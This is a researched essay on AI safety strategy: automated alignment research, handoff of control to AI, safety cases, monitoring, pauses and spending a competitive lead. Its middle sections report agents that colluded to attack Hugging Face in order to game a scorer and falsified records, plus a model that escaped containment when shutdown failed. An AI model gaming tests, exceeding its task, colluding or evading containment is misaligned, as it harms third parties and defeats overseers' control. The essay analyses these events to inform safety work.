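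The alternative is scalable oversight, a group of methods for helping people judge work that is too hard for them to judge unaided. Most of these methods break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about an answer until a person only has to judge the one point that decides the dispute. This suits a logical argument, which fails if a single step is false. It is less clear how to use it on a large number of uncertain findings, where each may be reasonable and the mistake lies in how somebody combined them.

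They also propose experiments in which someone already knows the right answer. Researchers could give an agent the notes from a project that finished after the agent's training data ends, and see whether it reaches the correct conclusion. One team could hide errors in papers while another tries to find them with AI help. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new results that people have time to check, which would leave fewer hidden connections to worry about. All of this seems worth doing before the endgame.

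Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles experimental science, from conceptual research, which relies more on argument, as philosophy does. He would automate empirical research first, because people are much better at checking it. The automated researchers could then help people understand how models generalise from their training and what happens inside them. With that understanding, people could judge an AI's conceptual work by how the AI produced it as well as by whether it looks right.

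Carlsmith accepts that this could fail, especially if the AI systems are scheming or developers don't leave enough time. The experiments of 2026 support the first half of his case, because agents did well at empirical work with measurable results. Nobody has yet shown that such work makes conceptual work trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues cite Carlsmith's essay for the idea that a good enough understanding of generalisation would solve much of their problem. They disagree with him more about how far to rely on this approach than about what to try.

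Another reason for hope is that checking research may be much easier than doing it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But they expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, so they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to understand.

What a company would do without automated research also matters. If it would hold back its next model until people understood the model better, a convincing but mistaken assessment could cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. If it would release the model anyway because a competitor was about to release one, even unreliable research probably makes things safer. The errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe are therefore most dangerous at a company that would otherwise have waited.

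### Handing over control

If the plan works, AI systems will end up doing most of the research that people's safety depends on. In the version Bowkis and colleagues describe, people hand over the main responsibility for research once agents are better than them at every relevant task. This is one kind of handoff, a term that Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) applies to any process in which humans give AI systems significant decision-making power.

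Some handoffs are much easier to reverse than others. A researcher who lets an agent choose the next experiment can overrule it later, but a company whose AI systems design their own successors, allocate its computing power and run its security might find that nobody on staff understands enough to take over again.

Apollo Research published a warning about handoff at AI companies in November 2026. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Apollo wants the government to find out quickly how far handoff has gone, by getting reports on how much of the research process companies have automated. Little is currently known about this outside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a January report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose, and that the first transparency laws for advanced AI don't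 focus on research automation. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic this autumn, but the public still could not see most of METR's best evidence.

The public argument that month was about a much larger handoff, in which AI would come to run society. Ball (2026) gave the idea its best-known name in *The Silent Consensus*. Dean Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, though he was giving his own views. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he explains that people in the industry expect this handoff because they think it is inevitable, though they don't necessarily think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a similar view from someone who builds AI at a large company. He told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option after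 superintelligence and feared extinction more.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Mills cited Amodei's remarks that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give orders to humans. She noted that he wants people to stay in charge in many cases, even where they would make worse decisions than AI.

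Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thinks developers may need to slow down or stop if AI is helping to build the next generation of AI without enough human supervision. Leike has also disavowed the silent consensus. OpenAI's Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

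In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz disagrees and finds Amodei's denial consistent with all his public statements. Either way, Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to maintain in the endgame, because designing the next model is a task and whoever does it may determine who governs.

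Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has tried to describe how people could stay in charge. By Mowshowitz's account, he would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and would keep aligned models far enough ahead that misaligned ones could never endanger the world. But Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path. His alternative would work only with some limit on how fast AI improves, and he has no good proposal for choosing or enforcing that limit.

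Mowshowitz replies that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to a handoff he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most leaders of AI companies know that people don't want a handoff, have nothing better to offer, and hope that they and their wiser AI systems will think of something. His failure to find a stable alternative doesn't show that one is impossible. But Amodei, Leike and Altman don't answer his argument just by saying what they oppose.

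Opposing a handover of control to AI may also not be enough to prevent it. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who observes that organisations have prospered for decades by betting on machines, and tend to give more of themselves over to AI whatever they originally set out to do. If that continues, a company that insists on checking its AI systems' decisions will fall behind one that doesn't. Control could then pass to AI gradually, without anybody deciding to give it up. The kind of capability limit OpenAI proposes would reduce this danger only if OpenAI's competitors accepted it too.

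## What must AI companies have ready beforehand?

A company that wants people to stay in control of its AI systems needs trained staff, working safeguards and the ability to stop. It may not have time to arrange these once the endgame begins. Eli Tyre, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Sam Bowman have each written a list of what should be ready.

Tyre's 2021 list is mostly about individual researchers. They need access to the most capable models, the skills to work on them, practice with new AI tools, enough rest, and a way to stay steady under great stress. Daniel Kokotajlo proposed adding drills so that people could rehearse the crisis. Someone who has never worked intensely for months does not know when their judgement starts to fail, and it would be better to learn this before the endgame.

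In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017 and released in 2022, Yudkowsky wants an organisation building AGI to have trustworthy people in command, the ability to keep discoveries secret, strong security, a commitment to the common good, staff who habitually look for ways their system could fail, and enough resources to compete. These are hard to improvise because they depend on whom the company has hired and promoted over many years.

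Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, gives the most detailed list in *The Checklist* (2024) and divides it into three stages.

In the first stage, before transformative AI, the company must learn to train models that are reliable enough to do research. It must also build safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model were trying to cause it. In the second stage, when its models are about as capable as human experts, the company must use them to work out how to align much more capable successors, while protecting them from the most advanced state-backed hackers. The third stage, when models are broadly superhuman, has no tasks. Bowman writes that "we hope not to have any", because by then the company will have made its most important decisions and probably could not recover from a major error.

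| Preparation | Tyre | Yudkowsky | Bowman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place at the frontier | Access to the best models | Enough resources to compete | Staying close to the most advanced developers |
| The right people | Skills, rest and steadiness | Staff who look for ways to fail | Teams whose job is to doubt the company's safety claims |
| Secrecy and security | – | Closed research, strong security | Protecting models and research secrets |
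| Being able to stop | – | Trustworthy command | Preparing to pause, or to withdraw a model |
| Outside judgement | – | – | Independent bodies that review safety claims |

All three lists include being at the frontier of AI development, which is awkward because it gives every careful company a reason to race. Bowman calls being at the frontier perhaps the top priority of his first stage, subject to strict safety rules.

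Bowman also argues that several items cannot wait. An important research secret may fit into a few sentences, so employees who leave will remember it, and improving security later cannot make it secret again. A good test for a dangerous ability takes many attempts to develop, so he wants the tests for each level of danger to be ready before models reach the level below. A company cannot set up its own independent reviewer at short notice, or perhaps at all, because the reviewer would have a conflict of interest.

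### The attack on Hugging Face

By 2026 the leading companies had many of these preparations on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among other elements, commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and six weeks later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

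The attack grew out of a cybersecurity test that began on 8 July. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board in five days. About 700 joined the attack.

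OpenAI had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. As the attack spread, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

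Together, the agents also achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Many wanted to alter the records of what they had done. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, the agents had falsified something, though only on a small scale. Their stated aim was always to fool the scorer rather than people, but people rely on the same records.

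According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full hacking ability. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI's public products behave, but better evidence about what can happen inside a company before release, when outsiders cannot see the model.

The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July, and the attack sped up on the 11th. It declined from the 12th, when many of the agents' runs had ended and the other agents had found little that would help with the scorer. OpenAI disclosed the attack later in July but was still investigating it when the outside investigators arrived. They published their report on 26 August, over six weeks after the events. Disclosure has been slower in other cases. In June, one of OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on an Australian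 government website, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the authorities heard about it only in September.

### Two pauses and a new set of rules

OpenAI first restricted its research computers. Some weeks later, on 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's full response, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company was also worried that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance.

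Before July, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, such as staff use of its best models, but not every run in which a model used tools. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models above a certain capability level. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to stronger AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely serious breach, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

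Monitored work needs about 20% more computing power. If a company's computing power were fixed, a ten-week project that depended entirely on monitored work would take twelve weeks.

The new arrangements failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an internal research model contacted an outside chatbot from a training environment that should have been offline. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to abandon that model's training and start again with better alignment measures.

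Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. This expectation is realistic, and it is a reason for AI companies to make pausing a routine operation.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets separate rules for research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a review before each move to wider use. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

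OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to stop the output even if Control Room itself breaks down. If staff had decided to stop the September run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the system would have ended it after about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

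Nearly all of those 19 minutes would have been spent on detection and acknowledgement, so a faster switch would now save little time. The July attack took days to develop, so a 20-minute delay would still have left time to interrupt it. The same delay might be too long for a more capable swarm that had a clear goal from the start.

These measures seem sensible, but OpenAI took about four months after the attack to get them all in place. That delay was tolerable because the agents it had in July were not capable enough to do irreversible damage. If the endgame lasts twelve months, as Cotra guesses, the same delay would take up a third of it and leave OpenAI without the finished system when it had the best chance of correcting mistakes.

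### What a safety case can and cannot show

OpenAI also wants a form of safety case for its training runs. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Companies in other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI companies share what they learn from writing safety cases and that governments encourage them to do so.

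A safety case has to specify the system, the situation in which people will use it and how much risk is acceptable. It then divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Suppose a company wants to let its staff use a new model as a programming agent. It might argue as follows:

1. The model cannot reach the internet from the company's computers.
2. If it does, monitoring will detect this within 15 minutes.
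3. Staff can then stop the model within another five minutes.
4. The model cannot cause a catastrophe in 20 minutes.

Attempts to break the containment might provide evidence for the first claim, and drills might provide it for the second and third. On 20 September the second claim would have been true but the first and third false, so the company would have depended entirely on the fourth. That claim is the hardest to test, because nobody can let a model try to cause a catastrophe. By writing the argument down, the company can at least see how much it is relying on that claim.

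The usual definition of a safety case refers to deploying a system, but the failures of July and September happened during testing and training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, therefore says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. But OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to be as rigorous as the aviation industry.

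Ordinary testing gives fairly weak assurance about rare failures. If a company runs an agent 3,000 times without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an experiment with 30,000 agents would produce about 30 failures. The calculation also assumes that agents act independently, and in July they did not. One agent set up the message board, and hundreds of others changed their behaviour after finding it. Testing agents one at a time could not have measured this effect, however many tests the company ran.

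Bowman pointed out in 2024 that once models can recognise a test, the company also needs a safety case for the test, showing that the model did not deliberately influence the result. Monitoring has a similar weakness. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports Pachocki's warning that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

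A safety case can currently support a limited claim, such as that a model of known ability is unlikely to do serious damage on well-guarded computers, but it cannot yet show that a model more capable than its testers has no dangerous aims. Bowman hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would provide some of the strongest evidence for this. He also wanted Anthropic to maintain a few draft safety cases in advance and to choose research partly by which gaps it would fill. This seems useful even if nobody completes the drafts, since researchers who find a gap two years early still have time to work on it.

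### Outside evaluators and emergency plans

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished or nearly finished models. They could not have found the July attack this way, because it took place inside OpenAI and involved an internal model. Evaluators now sometimes get access more like an employee's, as METR did at Anthropic in the autumn. For the July investigation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked without payment on OpenAI's premises for six days in total and received over a thousand complete records of what the agents did.

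Before the attack, METR had also run a pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal model. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to protect them well against a determined attempt to shut them down. The events of July fit this warning quite well, and it came early enough to be useful, yet OpenAI's isolation still failed. Outside assessment therefore does not help much unless somebody in the company has to act on it.

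The evaluators also depend on the company in other ways. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the July report, although Wijk and colleagues say that any important removals are noted in it. The evaluators' remit excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned repairs. The Decoder reported that, after the attack, METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing the work. A company that arranges this before an incident can decide what outsiders may see while it has nothing embarrassing to hide.

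Bowman wants to go further and let respected outside bodies decide whether a safety case is good enough. He called the lack of such bodies the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly solve. To be effective, they would need to be trusted so widely that people would suspect any company that avoided them, and a new organisation cannot earn that trust in a few months.

Somebody also has to plan for the safeguards failing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the European branch of the American policy research institute RAND, covers how companies and governments could detect an incident, pass on the warning and contain the system. Most of this means deciding beforehand what counts as an emergency, whom to call and who may order a shutdown. Otherwise, people may spend the first hours of an emergency arguing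 about these questions.

Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), also from RAND, considers what governments could do once a rogue AI had spread around the world. The options include shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing another AI to hunt the first. None looks promising, since each might fail or do enormous damage. This makes it much more important to respond while the system is still running on its developer's computers, where a switch like Control Room can reach it.

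Kokotajlo's drills are the cheapest preparation on any of the lists, and they could find the kind of failure that happened in September, when the detector and the person both did what they were supposed to but the next step failed. If the alert, the human response and the shutdown each worked 95% of the time, independently of each other, the sequence would work only 86% of the time. A company that tests each part separately might not notice this, so it would do better to test the full sequence without warning, including at night, when the person who knows how to stop the run by hand is asleep.

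### Do the preparations survive commercial pressure?

Companies write their own safety rules and can usually change them, so critics expect companies to loosen the rules when following them becomes expensive. OpenAI's earlier promise of computing power to its Superalignment team supports this view. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership reject its safety group's advice. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although the company says it would not do so lightly.

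Bowman suggests a test for such rules, which he names after Yann LeCun. If another company adopted the same rules and put someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense, the company should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way everybody can see. Rules that let the leadership overrule the safety group do not seem to pass, because their effect depends on what the leaders believe.

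OpenAI is under an unusual legal constraint. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company restructure only after it accepted 20 concessions. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. This could help a director who wants to stop, though a director could also sincerely believe that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead.

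The record of 2026 is better than a cynic would have predicted. OpenAI paused twice, kept its largest run on hold and accepted considerable monitoring overhead. On 28 September it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" because the company had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Customers value persistence, so OpenAI gave up something it could have sold.

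But OpenAI also kept selling its products. *Path to Astra*, which it published on 1 September, confirmed that the original Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, and described the stronger safeguards this required. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September Astra was in such demand that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The containment failure in training came nine days later. OpenAI was therefore launching a product and repairing its research computers in the same month, when both needed engineers and chips, though this does not prove that it released Astra too early.

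Competitors did not stop with it either. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, citing its 186-page risk report. The Next Web notes that both companies were then moving toward stock market listings. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, but Siddiqui reports that agreement could be difficult. President Trump, asked about AI that month, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

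Both pauses so far followed a visible failure, when stopping also protected the company's reputation and reduced its legal risk. One lasted two weeks and the other eleven days. Companies can therefore stop briefly after an embarrassing incident despite commercial pressure, but nobody has yet seen whether one would stop because of a worrying safety case alone. Bowman's list calls for a harder kind of pause, which lasts until adequate safeguards exist, however long that takes. Such a pause could easily make a leading company lose its lead, which an eleven-day pause is unlikely to do. Bowman accepts that it could even threaten the company's survival, and wants the company to prepare its finances and staff so that it can recover.

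## Can the leading developers stop just short of danger and spend their lead?

A company could limit the drawbacks of a long pause by waiting until its models are nearly dangerous, and then stopping only for as long as it can stay ahead. Its lead is the time it could stand still before its nearest competitor caught up. A company "spends" or "burns" its lead when it stops capability work and uses that time for safety research.

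Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls this Plan C. It goes as follows:

1. Developers who take misalignment seriously get as far ahead of careless developers as they can.
2. When their models are close to being dangerous, they stop together.
3. They study alignment with the most advanced models they can still manage.
4. They release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before a careless rival would release its own.

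Alexander wants the stop to come late because researchers could then work with AI that is just short of superintelligence. Releasing an aligned superintelligence first matters because it might be able to protect people from the one the rival builds soon afterwards. If it couldn't, there would be little benefit in being first.

Alexander discussed an earlier version of the idea in 2023, when he reviewed a debate among effective altruists about pausing AI. Supporters of a "surgical pause" wanted to delay the pause until it would do the most good. Companies have a limited lead and probably a limited willingness to stop, and a pause in 2023 would have used up some of both on fairly weak models.

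Plan C is Alexander's fallback. He prefers Plan A, a global pause that would hopefully last for decades. His dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of people who miss the difference between a global pause and a unilateral one. In it, a supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China both pause, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused alone.

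According to Alexander, until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more effort into Plan A after ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, but that they have now gone too far. He objects to a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which holds that careful companies and countries must stop even if everyone else keeps racing, and that worried employees must resign. He says this position includes no plan for what happens if the race continues.

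Plan A needs an alarmed public, informed politicians and the technology to verify a treaty, whereas Plan C needs careful companies that are well ahead, have good alignment teams and will actually stop. An action can therefore help one plan and harm the other. For example, an alignment researcher who resigns in protest might help alarm the public, but would leave the company with a weaker team when it stopped.

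### What is left of a lead

A company cannot use its whole lead for research. Nobody has measured how much it would lose, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose copying and theft let rivals catch up in three-quarters of the time they would otherwise need. The company stops training as soon as its staff suspect danger, then takes two weeks to confirm the suspicion and move people to safety work. It keeps the last four weeks for checking the results before release. Two companies would probably take longer to agree than one takes to decide, so they need four weeks at the start instead of two.

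| Lead | Weeks at the start | After copying and theft | After deciding | Left for research after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, six months | 26 | 19.5 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| One company, one month | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 | None (2.8 weeks short) |
| Two companies, six months together | 26 | 19.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| Two companies, two months together | 8.7 | 6.5 | 2.5 | None (1.5 weeks short) |

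The company with the six-month lead keeps about half of it for research, but the one with the one-month lead can't even finish checking its model before the rival catches up. On these assumptions, a single company needs a lead of more than eight weeks to do any research. Alexander gives six months for one company and two months for a pair as examples of possible leads, and the pair's two months would not be enough.

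The company could avoid losing the two weeks by continuing to train while it decides, but that would move it closer to the danger. Copying may be easier to prevent. A rival can train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation, but a company can make this much harder by not releasing the better model. Theft of the model itself would be far worse, because the lead could disappear in a day. A careless rival would then have the most advanced model while the careful company was still trying to align it. This is one reason Christiano worries about slowing down while the companies' security is weak.

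Even 13.5 weeks is much less than the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. To do that much research in 13.5 weeks, people and AI systems would have to work about four to eight times as fast as researchers do now. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and points out that the United States' lead over China is far shorter than that. If he is right, spending the lead would still leave a substantial risk, though it may reduce it.

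A lead can also shrink without theft. If AI doubles the speed at which a rival improves its models, the rival can cover a six-month gap in three months. The leader's own AI systems might widen the gap again, but only if the leader keeps using them for capability work, which it stops doing under this plan.

### One company's lead and a shared lead

Suppose company A is one month ahead of company B, and B is five months ahead of a careless company C. If A stops alone, B catches up after one month. If A and B agree to stop together, A has six months before C catches up, even though nobody's models have improved.

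This benefit depends on B agreeing to stop while it is behind. B might prefer to catch up first, because if the agreement broke down, A would have the better model. A and B would also have to agree on whose model to release at the end, because C would overtake B's model a month before it overtook A's.

The evidence on actual leads suggests that agreement matters a great deal. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic is in effect already following a version of Plan C, racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, after which it will pause to spend its lead. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

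Public test scores make this plausible. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, a change as large as the earlier gap between the two companies. By then, Astra shared first place with another Anthropic model, and Google was close behind. In the November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. About two weeks later, Michael Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) had both companies at 174.

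It isn't clear what being ahead means when companies are this close. Astra was ahead overall and set a record in mathematics, but Lee found that it scored 164 in software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. Software engineering is probably the more important skill for automating AI research, so the company with the higher overall score was not obviously closer to the danger point.

The leading companies are much further ahead of developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped, they might have about half a year before open-weight developers caught up in that skill. But other companies with closed models may be closer behind, and the gap in cybersecurity may differ from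 the gap in alignment-relevant abilities such as deception.

Computing power may give American companies a longer lead over Chinese ones than the scores suggest. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A Chinese developer might therefore find it fairly easy to copy what the leaders had already shown to be possible, but take longer to get through the last stage on its own.

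All these comparisons use released models, but the plan depends on unreleased ones. Parekh's *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (2026) describes an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that the strongest models they have built would be safe to release. One of these companies might be several months ahead without outsiders knowing. The report is also a bad sign for the last step of Plan C, which requires a company to release something much more capable than the models that already worry its staff.

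### Does building a lead speed up the race?

Careful developers must move faster than careless ones to have a lead to spend. This brings the danger closer for everyone, and rivals may respond by speeding up too. Suppose a company speeds up and adds three months to its lead, but brings the danger point forward by six months. The trade is worthwhile only if a month of research near the danger point is worth more than two ordinary months. Many supporters of late work would accept that it is. But if rivals speed up equally, the company loses six months of research time before the danger point and gains no lead. This autumn's close scores look more like the second case.

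Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes the case for staying ahead anyway. Safety measures such as monitoring and delays are expensive, and a company with a lead and some market power can afford more of them. If the leading companies stopped now, he argues, the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

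Decker also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If so, there is less reason to hurry now, because a company cannot save this year's lead for 2030. It would have to defend the lead until then, and every new model it released would show its rivals what was possible.

### Could a company stop at the right moment?

Nobody knows exactly where the danger point is. Suppose a company expects ten model upgrades and thinks each is equally likely to be the first dangerous one. If it wants no more than a 10% chance of going too far, it must stop after the first upgrade. If that upgrade is safe, the first dangerous one will on average be the sixth. The company will then have used its lead to study a model that is, on average, four upgrades weaker than the best one it could safely have studied. If it stopped after five upgrades instead, it would have a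 50% chance of having already gone too far.

Better tests for dangerous abilities would narrow this range, so they would make a lead more valuable and each model safer. Katja Grace argues that it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping it too much. This is convincing when a stop applies to everyone, but a single company in a race has more to lose by stopping early, because its lead may be gone by the time the danger arrives. Going too far could still be much worse, so the company should probably stop somewhat before its best guess of where the danger begins.

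After the pause, the company still has to build the dangerous system. If it has used its whole lead, it must build as fast as its rival, with no time to stop again if something goes wrong. A company with a 26-week lead might do better to spend 15 weeks near the danger point and save 11 for problems that appear only in the final system. That would leave much less time for the research the pause is meant to allow.

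A company that recognised the right moment to stop might still not stop. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and its revenue at $81 billion a year. OpenAI has about $750 billion of commitments and about $70 billion of annual revenue. Both companies have therefore committed more than ten years of current revenue, and they need customers to keep wanting their next models. But a stop in training need not end their existing business, because people could go on using the models they already have, as the supporter in Alexander's dialogue points out.

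So far, companies have made few commitments that would force them to stop. In the essay Lifland responds to, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would judge for itself whether that condition had been met. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, and sees getting them to honour the plan as something to work on beforehand.

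The effect of a pause also depends on what the company stops doing. In a model built by Lifland's group, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while the rest of the company's research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A company could therefore announce a six-week pause of this kind and use up hardly any of its lead.

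### Is it a plan to win because one is good?

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind Plan C. He thinks it is nearly the same as the openly nationalistic view that America should win the AI race because it is America, though the tone is very different. As he sees it, the argument in both cases is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should build it before the bad people do.

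Buterin argues against Alexander using a distinction from one of Alexander's older essays, between weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, and logical debate, which works better for people who are right. He thinks a race to superintelligence, like violence, works equally well for anyone. A careless company that sincerely believed it was careful could follow Plan C as faithfully as a careful one, and if several companies believed they were careful, they would all race.

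*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply. Alexander says he also prefers bargains that benefit everybody, so his first choice is a global pause and his second is a pause agreed among careful companies. But if people try their hardest to agree and fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to destroy its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

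Ben Pace thinks these are the wrong comparisons. He imagines drug cartels preparing to overthrow the government of Mexico. In response, a group of citizens raises an army to overthrow the government first, and promises to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The comparisons differ in how much danger the better side adds. Ukraine did not start its war, whereas the citizens' army is a new threat to the government. A careful AI company is more like Ukraine if careless companies would reach superintelligence at about the same time without it, and more like the citizens' army if its discoveries and investment make superintelligence arrive much sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been driving the pace of AI development this year, so it is hard to argue that either is merely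 responding to other companies.

Buterin's objection could still be right if some companies are more careful than others. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's and thinks the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Somebody can believe this and still not trust Anthropic to decide alone when to release a superintelligence. Outside evaluators with the power to delay the release would answer part of the objection, because people would have to rely less on the company's view of itself.

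### Does helping to build it need a better excuse?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the position that people building something that might kill everyone should stop, and tell others to stop too. He thinks anyone who continues needs a very good reason, so he puts the burden on supporters of Plan C to justify building dangerous AI, not on its critics to justify stopping.

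He grants Alexander's point that a global pause may well not happen and that the world should prepare for that. But he doubts that moderate calls to stop do much harm to Plan C, and thinks they may even help it. This seems plausible, because a company may find it easier to stop if its staff and customers expect it to. Extreme calls could do harm, for instance if every employee who worried about misalignment left.

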